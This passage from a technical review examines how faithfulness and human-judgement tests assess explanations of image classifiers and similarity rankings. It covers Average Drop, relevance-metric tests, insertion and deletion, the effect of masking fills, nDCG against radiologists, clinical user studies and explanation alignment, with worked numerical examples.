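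BiLRP explains similarity in the embedding, so a link between two watermarks does not prove that either determined a label. DualXDA connects similarity to class scores, since each training image's contribution to a score is a dot product of features times a fixed coefficient. Yolcu and colleagues use this to show the relevant features in both images. Lam and colleagues' distance would be even easier to explain, because the inner product for each boundary is a sum over the cells of one feature map. The difference between two images therefore splits exactly into a contribution from each cell of each image.

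## Testing group explanations and rankings against the network

So far, most evidence that an explanation holds for a whole group consists of example pictures that researchers chose. A stronger test is to change the images or the network and measure how the outputs respond. Lam and colleagues build explanations on one set of images, apply them to new images, and check whether the marked pixels alone keep the network's score high.

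### Reusing an explanation on unseen images

The researchers trained a VGG-19 network on each of four datasets: cats and dogs, male and female faces, retinal scans, and food and non-food. They clustered the reference images by their feature maps and built one explanation from the image nearest each cluster's centre. Each class had ten clusters on average, which gave 20 explanations for each two-class dataset and 40 for the retinal scans. They then drew 1,000 new images from each dataset's test data.

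For each new image $e$, the test finds a decision region that contains it and applies that region's channel weights to the image's own feature map. If no region contains the image, it uses the explanation from the nearest cluster. It then keeps the 20% of pixels with the most heat and turns the rest black, which gives the masked image $e'$. If $Y_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $S$ is the set of new images, the two measures are

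$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{e\in S}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_c(e)-Y_c(e'))}{Y_c(e)}$$

and

$$\text{Average Increase} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{e\in S}\mathbb{1}[Y_c(e) < Y_c(e')].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A good explanation has a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase. The calculation for three horse photographs might look like this.

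| Photograph | Score before masking | Score after masking | Relative drop | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.20 | No |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |

The Average Drop is 0.70/3, or 23.3%, and the Average Increase is 1/3, or 33.3%. The rise in the second photograph counts as a drop of zero, so it does not offset the falls in the other two. The Average Increase does not measure the size of a rise, and a high value is hard to get when the original scores are close to 100%.

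Lam and colleagues compared their method with Grad-CAM, two of its variants (Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM) and ACE, which clusters image patches. Each cell gives the Average Drop and then the Average Increase, both as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Representative interpretation | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2.0 / 30.7 | 2.3 / 32.9 | 3.1 / 29.1 | 3.7 / 28.1 | 36.3 / 1.4 |
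| Faces | 12.7 / 6.1 | 23.0 / 4.4 | 29.5 / 3.5 | 23.9 / 3.3 | 46.4 / 2.3 |
| Retinal scans | 12.6 / 27.5 | 35.3 / 22.0 | 21.0 / 23.2 | 14.1 / 25.6 | 65.4 / 4.4 |
| Food | 8.1 / 26.7 | 9.2 / 23.3 | 9.0 / 22.1 | 10.4 / 19.6 | 39.9 / 24.8 |

Their method had the lowest Average Drop on every dataset and the highest Average Increase on three, but Grad-CAM had a higher Average Increase on cats and dogs. The lead in Average Drop was large only on faces. On retinal scans, Score-CAM was 1.6 points behind, and its results had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs.

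### How fair the comparison was

None of the competing methods was built for this task. Grad-CAM computes its weights for one image, and Lam and colleagues extended it by applying those weights to other images. As the paddock photograph showed, weights taken from another image can hide the evidence the network used. The results confirm that one image's weights often transfer poorly, but averaging the Grad-CAM weights over all the images in a cluster would have made a stronger competitor. The maps of Lam and colleagues already average over several boundaries, which may account for some of their advantage.

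To explain a new image, the representative interpretations also used decision regions, while the other methods used the nearest cluster centre. The published procedure does not require that centre to have the same predicted label as the new image, so a scan labelled "normal" could get Grad-CAM weights computed for a disease. This is much less likely with decision regions, because the images in each one almost always share a label. Using Grad-CAM weights inside the decision regions would show how much of the representative interpretations' lead comes from the choice of group and how much from the weights.

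In a second version of the test, Lam and colleagues built 1,000 explanations from single reference images and applied each to up to 1,000 similar reference images. When they tested each explanation only on its own image, Score-CAM had a slightly lower Average Drop on three datasets, which they attribute to its aim of maximising the masked image's score. Their own method, representative interpretations, did better once they included other images. However, they chose the similar images differently for each method. They tested the competing methods on the nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, but tested representative interpretations on the top images in its own ranking, all from inside the decision region. Those images may have been easier to explain.

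Both versions report averages over many groups, so an Average Drop of 12.7% on the faces could mean that all 20 explanations worked moderately well, or that most worked very well and a few failed. Anyone relying on a particular group explanation needs the score for that group.

### Using decision regions as a classifier

A second test uses the decision regions without their heat maps. Every image in a region gets the label of the image the region was built from. An image in several regions gets its label from the region with the most reference images. Lam and colleagues measured coverage, the share of images in at least one region, and agreement, the share of covered images whose assigned label matches the network's. The table gives the results for the new images.

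| Dataset | Network's accuracy (%) | Agreement with the network (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Faces | 94.0 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Retinal scans | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Food | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.7 |

The faces provide the best evidence that the regions follow the network and not just the true labels. The network misclassified 60 of the 1,000 faces. The regions left about 18 faces uncovered and disagreed with the network on about 10 of the rest. Even if the network misclassified all 28 of these, the regions reproduced its other 32 errors. On cats and dogs, the network made only 12 errors and the regions disagreed with it on about 7 images, so these results provide little evidence about whether the regions share its errors.

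But high agreement is easy when the classes are already well separated in feature-map space, as they probably are in a network that is 98% accurate. A simple control would give each new image the predicted label of its nearest cluster centre. Boubekki and Clemmensen found that replacing a classifier's weights with one centroid per class barely changed accuracy, even on 200 species of bird. If nearest centres also matched the network on 99% of the cats and dogs, the regions' score would not be evidence for the boundaries. Lam and colleagues did not run this control, arguing that the competing methods' explanations cannot classify images.

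Even perfect agreement would not show that a region groups images by shared reasoning. In a two-class network with a single linear output layer, the method would put each class in its own region, regardless of the reasons for the labels, and still reach 100% agreement and coverage.

High coverage can also be misleading, because one huge region per class could produce it. Belonging to a region would then give no more information than the class label. It would help to know how many images each region contains and how much the regions overlap.

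Lam and colleagues sampled 50 boundaries, which is enough to reproduce the labels, since agreement levels off at about that number. But a different sample of 50 could lead the algorithm to choose other boundaries, which would change an image's heat map without changing its label.

### Three tests for rankings

Hanawa and colleagues propose three tests for relevance metrics, the functions that score how alike two images are to a model. They describe the tests as minimal requirements, so a metric that passes all three may still be poor. They ran the tests on two datasets each of images, text and tables, repeating each experiment ten times with 500 test items each time.

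The **model randomisation** test ranks the training images for the same query twice, once with the trained network and once with a network whose weights are random. The two networks process images differently, so the correlation between the two rankings should be near zero. Ranking by raw pixel distance fails this test because it ignores the network and gives the same ranking both times.

The **identical class** test requires the top-ranked training image to belong to the class that the network predicts for the query. Otherwise, the explanation could be that an image shows a cat because it resembles an image of a dog.

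In the **identical subclass** test, the researchers randomly merge the original classes into two new ones and train a network to tell them apart. For a correctly classified query, the top-ranked image must come from the same original class. For example, if cats and frogs are in the same new class, the best match for a cat must be another cat. The merging is random so that the result does not depend on a particular grouping of animals and vehicles.

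The table shows the results for seven metrics. The last two columns give the share of queries that passed, averaged over all the datasets and models.

| Relevance metric | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
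| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product of loss gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, the only metric that did well on all three tests. It did not always beat the cosine of last-layer features. On CIFAR-10 with a small network that was 72% accurate, the gradient cosine passed the identical class test for 99% of queries and the last-layer cosine passed it for 78%. With MobileNetV2, a larger network that was 89% accurate, the figures were 99% and 100%, respectively.

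Metrics could pass the randomisation test with correlations well above zero. With no real relationship, the correlation should fall between about −0.09 and 0.09. Hanawa and colleagues passed the last-layer cosine even though it reached 0.24 on handwritten digits and 0.60 on one of the table datasets. They failed metrics with correlations above about 0.7 on at least one dataset. These high values may arise because a network with random weights still tends to keep similar inputs close together. The gradient cosine stayed between −0.07 and 0.04 on the datasets they tested.

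### Why metrics fail, and what passing means

Influence functions did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 with the small network, finding an image of the right class for 10% of queries. Hanawa and colleagues trace such failures to the dot product, which favours long vectors. Replacing it with the cosine raised the pass rate of influence functions in the identical class test from 9% to 82% on handwritten digits, but only from 10% to 12% on CIFAR-10 with the small network, so long vectors cannot be the whole explanation.

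The gradient cosine's near-perfect score in the identical class test comes partly from its error factor, which depends on the labels. Hanawa and colleagues found that this factor alone did no better than chance in the identical subclass test, so the labels alone don't explain the gradient cosine's result there.

They describe the last two tests as measures of plausibility, because people who see a dog offered as the reason for "cat" may stop trusting a correct prediction. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and it is easy to pass. Even a metric that assigned random numbers based on the network's weights would pass it, since new weights would produce a new ranking.

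A metric can do well on the plausibility tests without being faithful to the network. Distance between raw inputs ignores the network, yet it did slightly better in the identical subclass test than the cosine of the last hidden layer (0.644 against 0.636). A faithful metric can also fail. If a network assigns a cat and a frog to class A because both sit on grass, the frog may be the best match for the cat, but the test counts it as an error. Hanawa and colleagues checked that the networks' activations formed clusters by subclass, but the clusters were vague on CIFAR-10. Even clear clusters would show only that the network represents the subclasses, not that it uses them.

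Neither test shows whether a horse that the network recognises by a watermark ranks closest to another watermarked horse, because any horse ranked closest would pass. Testing this requires images with a known shortcut, like those Delzer and Bender used to check clusters of heat maps.

### Insertion and deletion for pairs of images

In *X-MIR*, Hu, Vasu and Hoogs (2022) adapted two existing measures, insertion and deletion, to test explanations of individual matches in a ranking. They studied searches for similar images among chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The explanations are heat maps that show which regions of each retrieved image make it similar to the query.

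Deletion turns the pixels of the retrieved image grey, starting with the hottest, and computes the similarity to the query after each step:

$$s(q,\hat r) = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(f_q, f_{\hat r})\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the altered image and $f$ is an image's embedding. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Insertion starts from a blurred version of the retrieved image and restores the hottest pixels first. If the map is right, similarity falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

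Suppose two heat maps explain the same match, and deletion removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With the first map, the similarity goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the second, it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The averages, which approximate the areas, are 0.38 and 0.56, so the first map better identifies the pixels the similarity depends on.

Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map. Occlusion slides a small grey box over the retrieved image, the attention method uses gradients, and activation mapping compares the last convolutional features position by position. As a control, they scored maps made by networks with random weights. Each cell gives the trained network's score, then the control's.

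| Images | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Occlusion | 83.2 / 78.0 | 64.8 / 71.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Attention | 85.4 / 79.2 | 67.6 / 74.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Activation mapping | 85.5 / 79.1 | 67.5 / 74.5 |
| Skin lesions | Occlusion | 75.8 / 71.0 | 58.2 / 60.3 |
| Skin lesions | Attention | 75.1 / 72.1 | 56.8 / 61.4 |
| Skin lesions | Activation mapping | 75.2 / 72.1 | 56.6 / 61.1 |

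The trained networks' maps always scored better than the controls, so the scores depend on what the network has learned. But the differences are only about 2 to 7 points, because removing or restoring enough of any image changes its similarity to the query. Which method is best also depends on the measure. On the chest X-rays, occlusion had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score, and on the skin lesions it was the other way round.

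These measures test the explanation of a match, not the ranking. For example, an accurate heat map could show that two X-rays match because of the shoulder blades, but a doctor might still find the match useless.

### Enough for the label, or necessary for it

Some disagreements between measures arise because they test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two measures that other researchers had defined for text. Let $s(x)$ be the score for an input, $x^R$ the input with only the marked part $R$ left, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with that part removed. Then

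$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Lower values are better for sufficiency, and higher values are better for comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a horse photograph has a score of 0.9, and two explanations mark different regions of it.

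| Marked region | Score with only this region | Score without this region | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Horse's body | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The watermark is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it preserves more of the score on its own. The horse's body is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score more than removing the watermark does.

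Average Drop measures sufficiency as the fall in score relative to the original score, counting rises as zero. The reuse test therefore checks whether the marked pixels are enough for the label, but not whether the label depends on them. Lam and colleagues did not run the opposite test, which removes the marked 20% and keeps the rest. That test may matter more for finding shortcuts, since it shows what would happen if the watermark disappeared.

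Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is correct in general, and that the choice must depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. They also point out that a measure's rule for combining results needs a reason. Averaging over all the images in a group needs one too.

### Images unlike any in the training data

All these tests alter images, except those of Hanawa and colleagues and the one that uses decision regions as a classifier. The altered images can look very different from any the network has seen. For example, if 80% of a photograph is blacked out, its score may fall because evidence is missing or because the black area is unfamiliar. If the score stays high, the black area may itself favour the class, or its outline may reveal the animal's shape.

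Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the filling on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches in order of heat, tried different fillings, and recorded the area under the network's confidence curve. The "black" and "white" values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. "Minimum" is the lowest intensity in each scan. With attention masking, the network leaves the deleted patches out of its computation. The table shows three of the seven methods they studied and a random order of deletion. Lower values are better.

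| Order of deletion | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heat maps were hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, all three were clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues think the unfamiliar appearance of the filled scans is the likely cause. The order of the top two methods also depended on the filling, although the differences between them were small. The evidence comes from one network, which was only 57% accurate.

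Lam and colleagues' test used black pixels, which are a milder change because ordinary photographs contain black areas. An Average Drop of 2% on cats and dogs also shows that the network could still recognise most of the masked animals. But Lam and colleagues did not report the score for a random 20% of the pixels. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of the heat maps from the network's response to black. With two classes, a black background might favour one of them whatever the remaining pixels show.

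A method can also do well on these measures without describing the network's reasons. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map, can outperform leading methods on existing measures. Another common version of Average Drop has this weakness because it multiplies the image by its heat map. A map that marks almost everything as important leaves the image nearly unchanged, so the score hardly drops. Lam and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a fixed 20% of the pixels.

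In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce heat maps with good deletion and insertion scores. They had it rank regions during training because ranking single pixels could have let it exploit fine patterns to which the classifier is vulnerable. The resulting map would score well by causing classifier errors, without finding the evidence for the label. The paper describes both scores as proxies that depend on the filling and on how the image is altered.

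*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises a related concern about insertion. A high score shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the label only in the series of images the test creates, which depends on the filling, the masking method and the step size. The paper therefore also examines the network's hidden computation. This matters for group explanations because the network could give a masked image of a horse the same label as the original for a different reason.

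### Alternatives to black pixels

The simplest remedy is to use several fillings. Schinagl and colleagues average their results over black, uniform grey and a blurred copy of the image, so the result depends less on any one filling. All three can still produce unfamiliar images.

Another remedy, ROAD, fills the gaps with more natural values by estimating the missing pixels from their neighbours and adding some noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses both ROAD and a test that fills the gaps with the average colour. It removes pixels from most to least relevant and also in the reverse order. With 80% of an image missing, however, most of the network's input would be estimated, and the filled areas would lack fine detail.

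A third approach, ROAR, removes the marked pixels from the training images and trains a new network on the result. The new network is therefore tested on the kind of masked images it was trained on, but it is not the network being explained. If the original network relied on a watermark, a network trained without the watermark would have to learn something else. A large drop in accuracy would show that the removed pixels contained information about the class that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels, but not that the original network had used them.

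These remedies have not produced agreement among the tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* finds that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank heat-map methods differently.

Attention masking removes part of an image without requiring replacement pixels, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled way to do so. It works only for transformers, which process an image as separate patches and can leave some of them out. A convolutional network such as VGG-19 needs a value for every pixel. The method of Lam and colleagues requires a piecewise linear network, which rules out most transformers, so attention masking usually can't be used to test its explanations. One alternative is to remove a concept from the embedding instead of removing pixels, as Roberts and colleagues do, but the result then depends on how well the concepts describe the network.

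## Testing against human judgement

Human judgement can show whether people would put the images in the same order as the system does, and whether seeing the explanation helps them with a task, but not whether the ranking is faithful to the network. The first two results need not agree. A system could order X-rays exactly as a radiologist would without improving anyone's diagnoses, and a user could learn something from a ranking because its order is unexpected.

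### Searching for X-rays with the same disease

Radiologists who are unsure about an image often look for similar cases. The image that looks most similar overall can be a poor match, because the signs of a disease may occupy only a small part of the image. Silva, Pöllinger and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability-Guided Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval*, used heat maps to direct the search to that part. On a public set of chest X-rays, their ranking matched one experienced radiologist's judgements of similarity better than existing search methods did.

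In *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) extended the test to a second dataset and more radiologists. They studied pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumonia. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a convolutional network to tell X-rays with the disease from X-rays without it.
2. Compute a heat map for every image with Deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of LRP.
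3. Train a second network of the same design on the same task, but with the heat maps as its input instead of the X-rays.
4. Rank the images by how close their features are to the query's in the second-to-last layer of the second network.

If $S(x)$ is the heat map of image $x$ and $F$ gives the 1,024 features that the second network computes from it, the distance between two images is

$$d(x,x') = \lVert F(S(x)) - F(S(x'))\rVert.$$

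Like SpRAy, the method compares images by their heat maps, but it uses a trained network to compare them. The researchers also tried feeding the heat maps to the first network without training a second one. The rankings were worse, presumably because the first network had been trained on X-rays, which look very different from heat maps.

The second network receives the heat map but not the X-ray, so it can use only what the heat map preserves. If the first network relied on a mark that one hospital prints on its images, the heat maps would highlight the mark and the second network could rank images by it. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps capture only correlations and may highlight confounding information.

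For comparison, the researchers ranked the same images in three other ways: by the features of the first network, by the features of a network with a built-in attention mechanism, and by structural similarity (SSIM), a standard statistical measure that compares the pictures directly. The test used ten queries for pleural effusion and five for pneumonia, each with its own ten images to rank. An experienced radiologist set the reference order for each query by ranking its ten images by how close they were to it in disease severity. Two more radiologists ranked the effusion images, and another two ranked the pneumonia images. None of the networks had access to these rankings during training.

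### Scoring an order with nDCG

Mistakes at the top of a ranking matter most, since a doctor may look at only the first few images. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes this into account. Each image has a relevance $rel$ from the radiologist's order. The least similar image gets 1, and each place higher adds 0.5, so the most similar of ten images gets 5.5. For the first $p$ images in a method's ranking,

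$$\mathrm{DCG}_p = \sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $rel_i$ is the relevance of the image in position $i$. The numerator rewards relevant images, and the denominator reduces the reward further down the list. Dividing by the highest possible DCG, which the radiologist's own order achieves, gives the nDCG.

Suppose there are only four images, and the radiologist's order is A, B, C, D. Their relevances are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, so the numerators are 4.66, 3, 1.83 and 1. The denominators for the four positions are 1, 1.58, 2 and 2.32. If a method ranks them B, A, C, D, its DCG is

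$$\frac{3}{1}+\frac{4.66}{1.58}+\frac{1.83}{2}+\frac{1}{2.32} = 7.28.$$

| Order | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (the radiologist's) | 7.89 | 1.00 |
| A, B, D, C | 7.84 | 0.99 |
| B, A, C, D | 7.28 | 0.92 |
| D, C, B, A | 5.66 | 0.72 |

Swapping the top two images lowers nDCG far more than swapping the bottom two. A completely reversed order still scores well above zero, as the last row shows. With ten images and the relevances of the X-ray study, the reversed order scores 0.51 and a random order averages 0.70, so an nDCG of 0.8 is only 0.10 better than a random order averages. If only the top three positions count, the random average falls to 0.40.

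### Agreement with the radiologists

The method based on heat maps had the best nDCG for both diseases, whether the score was calculated over the top ten positions or the top three. Silva and colleagues present the scores as box plots, so the table gives only the order of the methods. The table also gives each network's F1 score as a classifier. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

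| Ranking by | Place, effusion | Place, pneumonia | F1, effusion | F1, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features from heat maps | 1 | 1 | 0.862 | 0.645 |
| Features with attention | 2 | 3 | 0.809 | 0.655 |
| Features of the first network | 3 | 2 | 0.790 | 0.620 |
| Structural similarity | 4 | 4 | – | – |

The attention network classified pneumonia most accurately, but its ranking of the pneumonia images was less like the radiologist's than the first network's was. A more accurate network therefore does not always rank images more like an expert would.

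The researchers scored the other radiologists against the same reference order, and the heat-map method did about as well as those radiologists. The strength of this result depends on how much the radiologists agreed with one another. In one pneumonia example, the second radiologist's top four were the images that the reference radiologist had ranked first, fifth, second and fourth, while the heat-map method's top four were those ranked first, seventh, sixth and fifth. The method's nDCG over all ten images was still above 0.8, because putting the right image first contributes almost half of the maximum DCG.

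Scores were generally lower for pneumonia. The reference radiologist considered X-rays insufficient to diagnose it definitively, and disagreed with several of the dataset labels used to train the networks. With only five queries, small differences between methods could be due to chance.

The choice of heat map may also have favoured the method. The researchers chose Deep Taylor decomposition partly because its maps best matched what their radiologist considered medically relevant. If the same radiologist supplied the reference order, as seems likely, some of the agreement came from that choice. Choosing a heat map this way is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, but it makes the result weaker evidence that heat maps in general bring rankings closer to human judgement.

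### Similar skin lesions as a diagnostic aid

In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to photographs of skin lesions and tested whether the results helped doctors. They kept the photograph's three colour channels and added the heat map as a fourth, because colour matters in these photographs and a heat map alone would discard it. They used the HAM10000 dataset of 10,015 images in seven diagnostic categories.

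The top-ranked image had the same diagnosis as the query 84% of the time, averaged over the categories, compared with 77% for a network without heat maps. Over the top nine images, the figures were 81% and 63%. With heat maps, the top image's match rate rose from 55% to 100% for dermatofibroma, a benign growth, but fell from 69% to 59% for a category of precancerous lesions and early carcinomas. Both categories were rare in the data. The network with heat maps also had an extra stage of training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the maps.

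To test the effect on doctors, the researchers recruited one dermatologist with more than 25 years of experience and eight residents. Each diagnosed 100 lesions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same lesions again, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six most similar images and their correct diagnoses beside each one.

| Measure | Without similar images | With similar images |
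|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (%) | 62.2 | 84.9 |
| Confidence when correct | 3.35 | 4.03 |
| Confidence when wrong | 2.72 | 2.90 |
| Melanomas missed, out of 64 | 21 | 14 |
| Other lesions diagnosed as melanoma | 171 | 81 |

The doctors corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 correct ones to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new diagnosis matched the majority of the six similar images. Anyone who always adopted the majority diagnosis would have been right 89.2% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors were on average. The improvement could therefore have come largely from copying the displayed diagnoses.

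Gassner and colleagues did not show any of the doctors the heat maps or results from the ordinary search. The study therefore suggests that similar images with known diagnoses help doctors, but it cannot show that heat maps made those images more helpful.

### Reading retinal scans with explanations

Lam and colleagues used retinal scans to test their group explanations on twenty people with no knowledge of retinal disease. The participants had ten minutes to read a tutorial on telling healthy eyes from eyes with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, and then took two tests.

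In the first test, each person judged 50 scans and saw the network's prediction for each one. They could answer "definite" or "maybe" for either diagnosis, or "not sure". A "definite" answer gained 2 points if correct and lost 2 if wrong, a "maybe" answer gained or lost 1, and "not sure" scored 0. The network was 97% accurate, but the researchers told participants that it was only 80% accurate, to imitate the distrust many people feel towards automated diagnosis.

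The second test used the same 50 scans in a new random order. Participants could now open the explanation for each scan. They could see similar scans, ordered by their distance across the boundaries of the decision region, and heat maps for the query and the similar scans. They could also enlarge the similar scans. The researchers counted each of these actions and subtracted each person's first score from their second.

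People who used the explanations more improved more on average. Lam and colleagues conclude that the explanations are highly effective in helping people make more accurate diagnoses, but the study's design does not rule out several other causes of the improvement.

Everyone took the test without explanations first and saw the same scans both times, so practice could have raised the second score. Few people would remember their answers to 50 questions in a new order, but participants might have become better at noticing the features that distinguish these scans.

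Practice alone would not explain why frequent users gained more, but participants chose how often to open an explanation. Those who opened many may have been more motivated and spent longer on every scan, and might have improved more even without explanations. The pattern is also based on few people. The researchers grouped the 20 participants by number of actions, in steps of 30 up to 150, and one of the five groups was empty, so the other four averaged five people each.

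A person could also gain points by simply trusting the network more. Suppose the network was right on 97% of these 50 scans. Someone who always gave its prediction as a "maybe" would expect to score

$$50\,(0.97\times 1 - 0.03\times 1) = 47.$$

Changing every answer to "definite" would double this to 94 out of 100, even if participants understood retinas no better. Participants who believed the false accuracy figure had a reason to be cautious at first, and a convincing picture might have been enough to reassure them.

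A sham explanation would test this possibility. Some participants could see random heat maps, or heat maps from another scan, with the same number of similar scans. If their scores rose as much as with real explanations, the content of those explanations would not be the cause. The similar scans need a separate control because they nearly always have the same predicted label as the query. People could learn from these extra examples what a diseased retina looks like, even if the ranking and the heat maps were wrong.

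The test also could not show whether explanations help people notice the network's mistakes. At 97% accuracy, the network would make only one or two mistakes in 50 scans, so a person who followed it blindly would still get almost every scan right. To measure this, researchers would need to include many more scans that the network gets wrong and score those scans separately.

### Comparing heat maps with human annotations

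User studies are slow and involve few images. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, describe a measure that covers thousands of decisions without new participants. It compares each heat map with a mask $H$ of the region that a person would consider important, which often comes from existing annotations such as a box around the object. They use two scores. The first keeps only the hottest pixels as a region $S'$ and computes its overlap with the human region (intersection over union):

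$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap S'|}{|H\cup S'|}.$$

If a horse covers 40 pixels and the heat map marks 30, of which 20 are on the horse, the union has 50 pixels and the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. The second score, the Pointing Game, is 1 if the hottest pixel lies inside the human region and 0 otherwise, so it does not penalise a network for using only part of the object. Averaging either score over a dataset gives the explanation alignment.

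Bang and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. They trained one network on images in which the colour matched the digit and another on images with random colours.

| Training images | Accuracy, matching colours (%) | Accuracy, random colours (%) | Hottest pixel in digit (%) | Hottest pixel in square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1 | 98.1 | 69.9 | 0.0 |
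| Matching colours | 99.6 | 46.1 | 4.8 | 93.7 |

On images with matching colours, accuracy did not reveal the shortcut, but the low alignment with the digit did. People could therefore notice that something was wrong without already suspecting the square.

The result is harder to interpret when people disagree about which region matters. The researchers trained networks to recognise smiles and treated the mouth as the region that matters to people. One network had learned to associate smiling with black hair. It was 93.6% accurate on test images with the same bias, but its hottest pixel was never in the mouth. For a network trained on balanced data, the hottest pixel was in the mouth in 26.3% of images.

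The researchers then trained three copies of the network on balanced data and compared their heat maps with several parts of the face. All three copies were 92% or 93% accurate.

| Network | Hottest pixel in mouth (%) | Hottest pixel in nose (%) | Hottest pixel anywhere on the skin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 2.0 | 99.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 54.3 | 100.0 |
| C | 39.0 | 29.8 | 99.9 |

If networks were judged only by their use of the mouth, network B would look as bad as the network that used hair colour, even though Bang and colleagues consider other facial features legitimate evidence of a smile. Low alignment is therefore a reason to inspect a network, but it does not prove that the network uses a shortcut. Nor does high alignment prove that the reasoning is sound, because a shortcut can lie inside the object. For example, a network might recognise apples only by their red colour.

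The researchers also compared 195 networks trained on ImageNet. The two scores ranked the networks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Average IoU depended heavily on the type of heat map, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, at least partly because plain gradients gave them blocky maps. Some networks were accurate but had low alignment, or were well aligned but not very accurate.

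An average over a whole class can also hide a group. If a network recognises a fifth of its horse images by a watermark, and the hottest pixel is on the horse in 90% of the rest, the average Pointing Game score is 0.72. Ordinary noise in the heat maps could produce the same score. Computing the score separately for each group found by SpRAy or a similar method would give 0 for the watermark group and 0.9 for the others. Bang and colleagues did not try this, but their measure would suit it.

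### Heat maps for human comparisons

Explanation alignment uses human annotations to judge a network, whereas *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (Truong, Pesenti and Hasson, 2024) uses a network to explain how people compare images. It compares human ratings of how similar pairs of images are with the network's own similarity for each pair. The Alignment Importance Score of a channel in the last convolutional layer is that channel's unique contribution to the agreement between the two sets of similarities.

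To check the scores, Truong and colleagues kept only the channels that scored high on one set of images and used them to predict human ratings for other images. These channels gave better predictions than the full set of channels. The researchers then made a heat map for each image showing where the high-scoring channels are active, which marks the areas that matter most when people compare the image with others in the set. The maps mostly resembled the output of a model that predicts where people look. There were exceptions, because the features that matter for a comparison are not always the most eye-catching.

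These maps describe human judgement and do not explain the network's own decisions. Suppose one channel responds to watermarks, which people ignore when they compare horses. That channel would get a low score and disappear from the map, even if the network's labels depended on it. For such a network, selecting channels this way makes a ranking match human judgement more closely but reflect the network's reasoning less faithfully.

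### The same predictions for different reasons

Truong and colleagues' approach assumes that a network that predicts human judgements well also uses evidence similar to what people use. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments* (April 2026), Re Depaolini and Hasson tested this assumption for ratings of how authentic an image looks. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated. They kept the weights of six pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small additional network on top of each to predict the average rating.

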